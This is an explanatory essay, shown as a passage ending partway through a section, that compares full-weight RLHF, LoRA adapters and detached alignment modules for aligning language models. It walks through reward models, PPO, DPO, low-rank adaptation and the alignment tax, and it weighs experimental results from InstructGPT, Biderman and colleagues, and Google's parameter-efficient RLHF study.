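# Adapter-Based Alignment Compared with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

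## RLHF, adapters and separate alignment modules

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues documents fairly well but is rather bad at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplied the right name but continued with fragments about a governor, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

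Alignment here means further training that moves a model's answers towards what people want from it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on those predictions. Classic RLHF updates all of the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Two alternatives leave the weights unchanged. Developers can use RLHF to train only an adapter, a small set of new parameters placed inside the model, or they can add a separate alignment module, a separately trained component that corrects or steers the model's output.

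### RLHF on one prompt

Lambert gives the example of a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." The example is useful because this prompt doesn't have a correct answer the way a sum does.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A contractor writes a good reply, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT models, OpenAI's early and much-copied application of RLHF to general instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The fine-tuned model replies to the panicking user, whereas a pretrained model might continue the message. But a demonstration doesn't show which of two passable replies is better, so the developers also need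 comparisons.

The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same prompt. Lambert gives an example of two replies that differ mainly in manner. The blunt one tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests running through the slides once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. A labeller marks the better reply. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine replies at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs from one prompt. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data contain a good deal of disagreement.

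Those pairs train the reward model. It is usually a language model whose final layer now produces a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of choice, ties the scores to the labellers' behaviour:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the warm reply scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2 (invented figures), the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the warm one is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The resulting model is only a decent predictor. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into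 five groups and trained on four, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model in training is called the policy and is treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. It generates a reply to the panicking user, and the reward model scores that reply. An update then makes similar replies more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The prompts at this stage (31,000 for InstructGPT) need no human labels, although developers can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the cycle. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning works token by token towards one given text, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also teaches the model which ones to avoid.

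### The objective, and the four models behind it

If the policy only maximised reward, it would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges it for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

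The first term is the expected reward over prompts $x$ from the training set and answers $y$ from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by the constant $\beta$. KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In practice, the training code subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each token. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, write that the penalty is meant to preserve what the starting model already knew and to limit the exploitation of flaws in the reward.

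The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look because both DPO and the idea of a detached module make more sense afterwards. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. Imagine that only the two replies above exist, that the reference model gives the warm one a 20% chance, and that its reward is one point higher. With $\beta=2$ the optimal policy gives the warm reply 29%, with $\beta=0.5$ it gives 65%, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9%. A low $\beta$ thus stakes nearly everything on the reward model being right, and overoptimisation (raising the measured reward past the point where true quality stops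 improving) becomes the danger.

Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Classic RLHF approximates it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses four models. The table follows the common setup in *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Starts as | During PPO | Job |
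|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Copy of the supervised fine-tuned model | Trains | Writes the answers |
| Value model (or critic) | Copy of the reward model | Trains | Estimates the reward to expect |
| Reward model | Product of the comparison stage | Frozen | Scores the answers |
| Reference model | Copy of the supervised fine-tuned model | Frozen | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |

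The four models can differ in size; Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. *HetRL* (2025) describes the order of one training step. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reference model then computes the probability of each token in the answers, the reward model scores them, and the value model produces its estimates. Finally, the weights of the policy and the value model are updated. A run repeats this cycle hundreds of times, according to *OPPO* (2025).

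The value model estimates the reward that a prompt usually earns. Without this baseline, a reward of 10 is meaningless, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether an answer becomes more or less probable. PPO also clips each update, so the policy gains nothing by changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The KL penalty separately limits how far the policy moves from its starting point over all updates.

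Newer algorithms need fewer models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the check supplies a verifiable reward and no reward model is needed. Lambert treats training with verifiable rewards as a separate branch from RLHF. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a prominent test of adapters in reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems and used no human preferences, so its results apply to RLHF only indirectly.

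Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further and removes the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

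$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the example of the panicking user, DPO would raise the warm reply's probability relative to the blunt one's, measuring both against the reference model. It needs two models instead of four and generates no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

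### What an adapter changes

All of the above concerns what the model learns from. An adapter concerns where the learning goes. The dominant kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices, that transform the signal passing through each layer. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

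$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. Here $r$ is the rank (unrelated to the reward), and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. Training updates only $A$ and $B$.

A low-rank adapter has far fewer numbers to train than the full matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full training adjusts all 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the full count. In general, an adapter of rank $r$ for a $d$ by $k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ numbers, so doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an 11,008 by 4,096 matrix in Meta's Llama 2 7B, where a rank-4 adapter trains 60,416 numbers instead of 45,088,768.

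LoRA can change every entry of $W$, even though it trains only 0.39% as many parameters as the matrix contains, because the product $BA$ is itself a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. The low rank limits how varied the change can be. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one fixed direction to its output. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pieces per matrix, whereas full training has up to 4096. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a pretrained model to a new task needs only a low-rank change. Much of the disagreement between advocates of adapters and advocates of full training is about whether this holds for learning human preferences.

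At the start of training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the frozen one. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing $W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and storing the result in place of $W$. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original, and to anyone who downloads it, it looks like any other fine-tuned model. Anyone who still has $A$ and $B$ can restore $W$ by subtracting the same product. Alternatively, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and have the server add its contribution during each computation. One frozen model can then serve many adapters at once, for different customers or tasks, and switching the adapter off restores the original behaviour.

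LoRA is one of several adapter designs. Older adapters insert extra layers that the hardware must run in sequence with the rest and that developers cannot merge into existing matrices. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) also discusses prompt and prefix tuning, which learn additional vectors for the model to process alongside the user's text. These vectors take up context and add some computation to every answer. LoRA became the standard partly because developers can merge it into the model's weights.

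Running RLHF through LoRA requires no new theory. Santacroce and colleagues added LoRA matrices to the policy and the value model, then ran PPO as before, with the same kind of reward model and the same KL penalty. Because the policy and the reference model differ only in the adapter, they could recover the reference model by turning the adapter off instead of keeping a second copy in memory. They could recover the reward model from the value model in the same way, so the run needed two full models instead of four. The frozen model in such a run has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, so "frozen" describes only the reinforcement learning stage, not how developers did the earlier fine-tuning.

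### Modules outside the model

A detached module works on the output of a frozen model, which is then called the upstream model. The idea predates most current systems. Ouyang and colleagues already cited work that steered a language model with a second, usually smaller one, including variants that aimed to reduce toxic output. These modules can intervene at two points.

Some alignment modules adjust token choices. At each position, the upstream model produces probabilities for the next token, the module produces an adjustment, and the system samples from the combination. With the panicking user, the module might lower the probability of a brusque opening and raise that of a sympathetic one. The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests why this could work in principle. The ideal policy is the reference model's distribution times a correction factor, and that factor does not have to be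 built into the reference model's weights. However, the factor applies to whole answers, so a module working token by token has to estimate how good an unfinished answer will turn out to be. The module also needs the upstream model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model do not always expose.

Other modules correct finished answers. The upstream model writes its whole reply, then the module reads the prompt and reply together and writes a corrected version. Because the module needs only text, it can work with a model whose weights and output probabilities are inaccessible, but it has to generate the answer a second time.

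A LoRA adapter changes the model's internal computation, while a detached module only receives the model's output. The two are easy to confuse because both can be removed and both leave the original weights unchanged on disk. An adapter can also be stored in a separate file, and Mao and colleagues, like many others, call LoRA matrices plug-ins. But a change in an early layer alters what every later layer receives, so an adapter can affect how the model arrives at an answer. It also fits only the architecture it was trained on. A detached module cannot influence how the upstream model computes its output. This is a limitation, but it is also why one module might serve several upstream models.

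### Training signal and location of the change

RLHF uses human preferences, delivered through a reward, as its training signal. An adapter stores the changes that training makes, so developers can combine the two freely. Hu and colleagues described LoRA as independent of the training objective, and people have used it with demonstrations, PPO, DPO and verifiable rewards. Developers could even train a detached module through RLHF and store the result in its own LoRA adapter.

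"Adapters versus RLHF" therefore covers two comparisons that need separate evidence. The first, between adapter RLHF and full-weight RLHF, can be a controlled experiment in which only the trained parameters differ, with the same prompts, reward model and algorithm. A difference in results is then evidence about the effect of where the learned changes are stored. The second, between a detached module and RLHF, compares whole procedures, which usually differ in data, loss and model size as well as in where the changes are stored. If the module performs better, any of these differences could be the reason.

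Advocates of full-weight RLHF argue that preferences can bear on everything a model does, so training should be free to change any weight. Advocates of adapter RLHF answer that the same signal needs only a small, low-rank change, which is cheaper to train and easier to store, swap and withdraw. A third position favors leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate module, which its owner can train once, inspect and attach to models that only their developers can retrain. The three positions differ on what each approach costs to train and run, how much engineering it takes, how heavily it depends on a well-designed reward, and how well the alignment withstands attempts to remove or bypass it.

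## The case for training all of the model's weights

The first argument for full-weight RLHF is its record. InstructGPT made RLHF credible as a way to train general assistants, and its developers trained the model's existing weights instead of adding new ones.

### The InstructGPT result

Ouyang and colleagues started from three sizes of OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Most of their prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers use its models. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers compared answers from GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt, the supervised fine-tuned model, and the models trained with PPO.

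Each step along that list improved the answers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with worked examples 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't simply learned the first group's tastes.

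InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 were uneven. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request, and it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

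Not all fine-tuning worked as well as InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The researchers think this is because public collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

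All this took little compute compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), and the supervised stage took 4.9. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the PPO run used about 1.6% as much compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was better value than spending more on larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. The ratio is from 2022, though, and is unlikely to hold for developers who now run many separate rounds of reinforcement learning.

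The results are strong evidence for RLHF, but they don't show how many weights it needs to change, because the researchers didn't run the same training through an adapter.

### What developers train now

Developers who release their models often describe the stages of post-training in some detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, covers supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. But a list of stages doesn't show which weights change. For two large Chinese models, the best clues about which weights change are in the engineering details.

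*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then combined them by on-policy distillation: the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. With specialists $\pi_{E_1},\dots,\pi_{E_N}$ and a weight $w_i$ for each, training minimises

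$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big]$$

Two details suggest that DeepSeek trained all the weights. During post-training, the optimiser keeps high-precision master copies of the model's expert weights (the blocks that hold most of its parameters) and applies gradients to them. The training system also fetches the specialists' weights from central storage as needed, and DeepSeek designed it for specialists with trillions of parameters each. Adapters on one shared frozen model would need neither arrangement. Still, this is an inference from the design of its training system. DeepSeek's stated reason for its procedure is that distillation avoids the loss of performance common when developers merge weights or train on every task in a single reinforcement learning run. That reason would also apply to specialists trained through adapters.

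DeepSeek has also moved away from classic RLHF. For tasks without a checkable answer, it replaced the reward model that outputs a single score with the policy, which evaluates answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy to both write and evaluate answers, using only a small set of human annotations.

The evidence for GLM-5 is weaker. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one open-source framework, slime, for all of the model's reinforcement learning. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), slime's standard pipeline sends a full weight update from the machines that train the policy to those that generate its answers. This is consistent with full-weight training but doesn't prove that GLM-5 was trained that way. Some newer software supports both full training and LoRA. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a framework for production use, presents LoRA as a way to avoid most of the resource use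 of full training, though only one of the framework's training backends supports it so far.

How the closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, currently train their models is best treated as unknown. The InstructGPT paper describes what OpenAI did in 2022, which does not establish how today's flagship models are trained.

### Room to learn

The theoretical argument for full training is that an adapter may lack the capacity to produce good behaviour. If good behaviour requires a more varied change to the weights than the adapter's rank allows, the adapter will fall short however long it trains.

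Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested this on Llama 2 7B in programming and mathematics. In one set of runs they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In the other they trained on question-and-answer data, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, with up to 16 passes through it. They trained LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on all the main matrices, and searched for a good learning rate for each method, since a bad one can make either method look weak. The scores below are the share of problems solved on HumanEval (164 short Python tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

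| Training | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 | Best score, full training |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Code, questions and answers | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 0.634 | 0.642 |

LoRA fell clearly behind full training on the large datasets. In code, its best result after 20 billion tokens roughly matched full training's result after 4 billion. It caught up on the smaller question-and-answer sets, but in code only at rank 256, which is high by usual standards. After four passes over the code set, LoRA scored 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues also measured the change that full training makes to each weight matrix and found that its rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. This counts against the hypothesis that adaptation needs only a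 low-rank change, at least for subjects this demanding. Some of the high-rank change may have been unnecessary, though, since LoRA at rank 256 did just as well on the code questions.

Full training on code made the model forget more of its old abilities than LoRA did. The researchers measured this by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and school science, unrelated to the new subject. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully trained model scored 0.545 and the rank-256 LoRA model 0.617. After training on code questions, the gap was wider, at 0.414 for full training and 0.509 for rank-64 LoRA. After training on mathematics, there was hardly any difference. A model that changes less will forget less, so it is fairer to compare how much each method forgets for a given amount learned. On that measure, LoRA tended to do better in code and full training in mathematics.

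These were all supervised runs, so they bear on RLHF only indirectly. RLHF's single score per answer carries far less information than a target for every token, so a limit that LoRA reaches on billions of tokens of code may never matter for preferences. One result in the same paper points that way, since LoRA matched full training in chat quality on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of instructions and conversations, even at lower ranks. Li and colleagues also review direct evidence that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning.

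*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to alignment. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on text with varying shares of pro-Democratic examples, using five sequences of post-training built from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. On unbalanced data, both LoRA and full training amplified the model's political preferences, and full training amplified them more on average. This is some evidence that full training absorbs more of the signal in the data, although the signal here was a skew that a developer may not want the model to absorb. The researchers also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, which may explain some of the difference.

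*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) compares full training with LoRA on held-out tasks. A fully trained Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.311, against 0.267 for its best LoRA version at rank 32. The 0.044 lead is respectable but modest given the noise, since the paper's two held-out scores for full training of the 9-billion-parameter model, 0.484 and 0.456, differ by 0.028. The scores also measure success at tasks, and the result may not hold for human preferences.

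*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30% of a model's parameters, judging by fairly coarse comparisons of saved models. This is partly because reinforcement learning uses small learning rates, and the usual 16-bit number format rounds many tiny changes away. A change to few entries can still have high rank. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix alters only 0.02% of its entries, but the change has rank 4096, so no rank-8 adapter could reproduce it. The finding therefore doesn't refute the capacity argument, although nobody has shown that RLHF needs changes of that kind.

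### One model to serve

Full-weight training also produces a single model, so the developer has no separate adapter file to keep compatible with it and no extra computation to run for each answer. Users receive only the model that passed the developer's tests.

DeepSeek's engineers applied similar reasoning to a related problem. Developers usually use a separate small model to decide whether a chatbot needs to search the web before it replies, and that model must process the user's text again from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training the main model to make this decision instead, in response to special tokens. The main model can reuse the computation it has already done, so the user waits less, and the engineers no longer have to maintain a second model.

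This is a good argument against a detached module, which adds this kind of second component, but a weak one against LoRA, because merging the adapter also leaves the developer with one ordinary model.

### The alignment tax

The obvious objection is that a method free to change every weight is also free to damage what those weights already did. Ouyang and colleagues met the problem at once. After PPO their models did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, translation and some other standard tests. They called this an alignment tax, and worried that a high one would encourage people to use unaligned models. Their remedy was to keep training on some pretraining text during PPO, by adding this term to the objective:

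$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the pretraining text counts. Including this text reduced the drop in scores on every test without lowering the labellers' ratings much, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests.

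*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that full-weight reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B cut its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 0.458 to 0.222 when the model reasoned at length before answering. Runs with LoRA stayed near the original level. The comparison wasn't controlled, since one LoRA run used a larger model and the LoRA runs stored the frozen weights at lower precision. Even so, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and a developer who tested only short, direct answers could have missed it.

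Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the best reply to the objection in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations and then aligned it on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Their main method, which is simpler than PPO, was to generate 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, fine-tune the model on the highest-reward answer to each prompt, and repeat. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too.

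They then compared ways of limiting the damage. They stopped training early, penalised changes to the weights, penalised changes to the model's outputs, trained through LoRA, and replayed pretraining text much as OpenAI had. The remaining method was weight averaging, which needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the developer simply computes

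$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta$$

and tries values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.54 at $\lambda=0.4$.

Every method gave up some reward to preserve old abilities, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including LoRA. Replay beat it on only one of three groups of tests, even with four times as much old text as alignment data. (The paper's introduction and results section are inconsistent about which group that was.) In separate PPO runs, averaging also did much better than a stronger KL penalty. This suggests that a developer worried about forgetting can train all the weights and then average them with the original weights, and may do better than by restricting training to an adapter from the start.

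I would be wrong to treat LoRA's defeat as final, however.

 

For this comparison, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on high-reward answers they had already collected, which is closer to supervised training than to PPO. LoRA's results also depended heavily on which layers it adapted. When they adapted only one type of layer, no rank below 512 aligned the model acceptably, but when they included the attention layers, rank 16 was enough. Averaging with the original weights is also possible with an adapter. If the adapter adds a change $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$, averaging gives $(1-\lambda)W+\lambda(W+\Delta)=W+\lambda\Delta$, which scales down the adapter's change.

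Their PPO runs also showed a weakness of full training. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, the fully trained policy collapsed before reaching its best reward, sometimes refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. The researchers say LoRA could reach a higher reward because it trained more stably.

Lin and colleagues improved on plain averaging by dividing the network into three blocks of layers and choosing a separate $\lambda$ for each. This gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities after rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Both methods also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral 7B.

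Later work supports parts of this result. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues for merging models to protect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) reports that averaging several LoRA checkpoints from one preference-training run raised a combined score for toxicity and truthfulness by about 1% over the final checkpoint, though this score measures alignment rather than retained abilities. DeepSeek's preference for distillation over merging suggests the opposite, but DeepSeek was combining many specialist models, which is harder than moving one model's weights back towards their starting values. Other proposed remedies include choosing the preference data more carefully, in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*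 (2026), and constraining the direction of each update, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026). The finding that averaging beats LoRA and the other alternatives still rests mainly on one 3-billion-parameter model from 2023.

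## The case for running RLHF through adapters

Lin and colleagues treated LoRA mainly as a way to limit forgetting. Advocates of adapter RLHF go further and claim that an adapter can learn human preferences as well as full training can. If they are right, most of the updates in full-weight RLHF are unnecessary. In 2024, researchers at Google tested the claim in a controlled comparison.

### Google's comparison

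In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models with adapters and with full fine-tuning on six datasets. Their adapter method, PE-RLHF, uses LoRA to train the reward model, the policy and the value model. They put adapters only in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. On the text tasks, the adapters made up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. They replaced PPO with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, and kept the KL penalty.

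Three of the datasets record human preferences. One has 42,000 comparisons of replies for harmlessness, another uses Reddit votes to infer which answers people found helpful, and the third has 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A fourth task, summarising chat messages, reused the reward model from the Reddit summaries. For the remaining two, people demonstrated how to operate an Android phone or answered questions about pictures instead of comparing outputs, so these tasks are further from RLHF in the strict sense.

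The researchers trained three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (XXS, XS and S) for the text and phone tasks, and used Gemini Pro for the visual questions. They gave every policy on a given dataset the same reward model, so differences between policies couldn't come from the reward model. A larger PaLM 2 judged the results. For summaries, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same summary both times.

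The table gives the scores for PaLM 2 S. The harmlessness row shows the share of replies that the judge called harmless, the next three rows show win rates against a baseline, and the last row shows the share of correct actions.

| Task | Supervised only | LoRA, rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.5% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
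| Helpfulness | 50% | 57.9% | 60.1% | 58.3% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50% | 85% | 84.2% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 87% |
| Message summaries | 50% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 73.4% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Phone actions | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of RLHF improved greatly on supervised fine-tuning, and most of the gaps between them are small. The paper's headline table reports LoRA policies at whichever rank did best on each task. On that basis, LoRA did better than full training on harmlessness (98.2% against 96.6%), message summaries and phone actions. It did worse on helpfulness (61.3% against 63.0%) and slightly worse on Reddit summaries. It also did worse on the visual questions, where full training raised accuracy by 5.5 points over the supervised model and the best adapter, at rank 32, raised it by 3.9.

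Choosing the rank after seeing the results slightly overstates LoRA's performance. If rank 16 had been fixed in advance, LoRA would have trailed by 0.2 points on harmlessness instead of leading, and its gain on visual questions would have shrunk to 3.1 points. The other results would have been the same.

The effect of rank is less clear. Sidahmed and colleagues write in the text that policies do better as the rank rises, but in the caption for the same results they report no significant variation. The results partly support both statements. Rank made little difference to harmlessness or message summaries, but on phone actions the rank-1 adapter did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. Helpfulness also improved between rank 1 and rank 16, though not steadily. Rank had no consistent effect on the reward models, and those trained through LoRA were about as accurate as the fully trained ones.

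Model size seems to matter more. With PaLM 2 XXS, the smallest model, LoRA won 31.7% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and full training won 48.4%. Sidahmed and colleagues describe the smallest model's shortfall as marginal, but a gap of 16.7 points seems too large to call marginal. The table gives the same 31.7% for LoRA on message summaries, so a copying error is possible. The middle size has an equally odd result that favors LoRA, which scored 69.4% on phone actions. Full training scored 52.4%, slightly above the supervised model's 48.5%.

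Gaps this large in both directions may mean that some of the runs used unsuitable settings. For reward models, the researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for LoRA and full training. On harmlessness and Reddit summaries, the best rate for LoRA was 10 to 20 times that for full training. For the policies, they report only one rate per task, not one for each method.

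The judge is another source of uncertainty. Sidahmed and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 50 samples, and it agreed with them 77.2% of the time on summaries and 90.7% on harmlessness. With so few samples, the first figure could be off by about 12 points either way. The tables also give a single score per setting, so leads of one or two points mean little. LoRA saved memory and time, but the evidence on quality suggests rough parity with full fine-tuning in the largest models they trained, although the researchers call LoRA a "superior alternative to full fine-tuning" for RLHF.

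Some smaller-scale work also uses learned rewards. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) ran PPO through LoRA, building on the open-source AlpacaFarm project, and found that performance could stay good even without the KL penalty. Li and colleagues, apparently describing the same work, say that LoRA-based PPO on Meta's LLaMA-7B matched or slightly beat full training. *LinEAS* (2025) used PPO and LoRA to reduce toxic output, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Its search over ranks 2, 4 and 8 selected rank 2 with both 32 and 1,024 training samples. This suggests that a larger adapter added little on a narrow task, although the paper included no fully trained model for comparison.

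### Learning rates and layers

*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines published in September 2025, is the best-known argument that LoRA can match full training. The company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells Tinker, a service for training models through LoRA. It announced Tinker, its first product, days after the post, and timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) remarked that the post had paved the way for it. The experiments were careful, though, and other people have since repeated parts of them.

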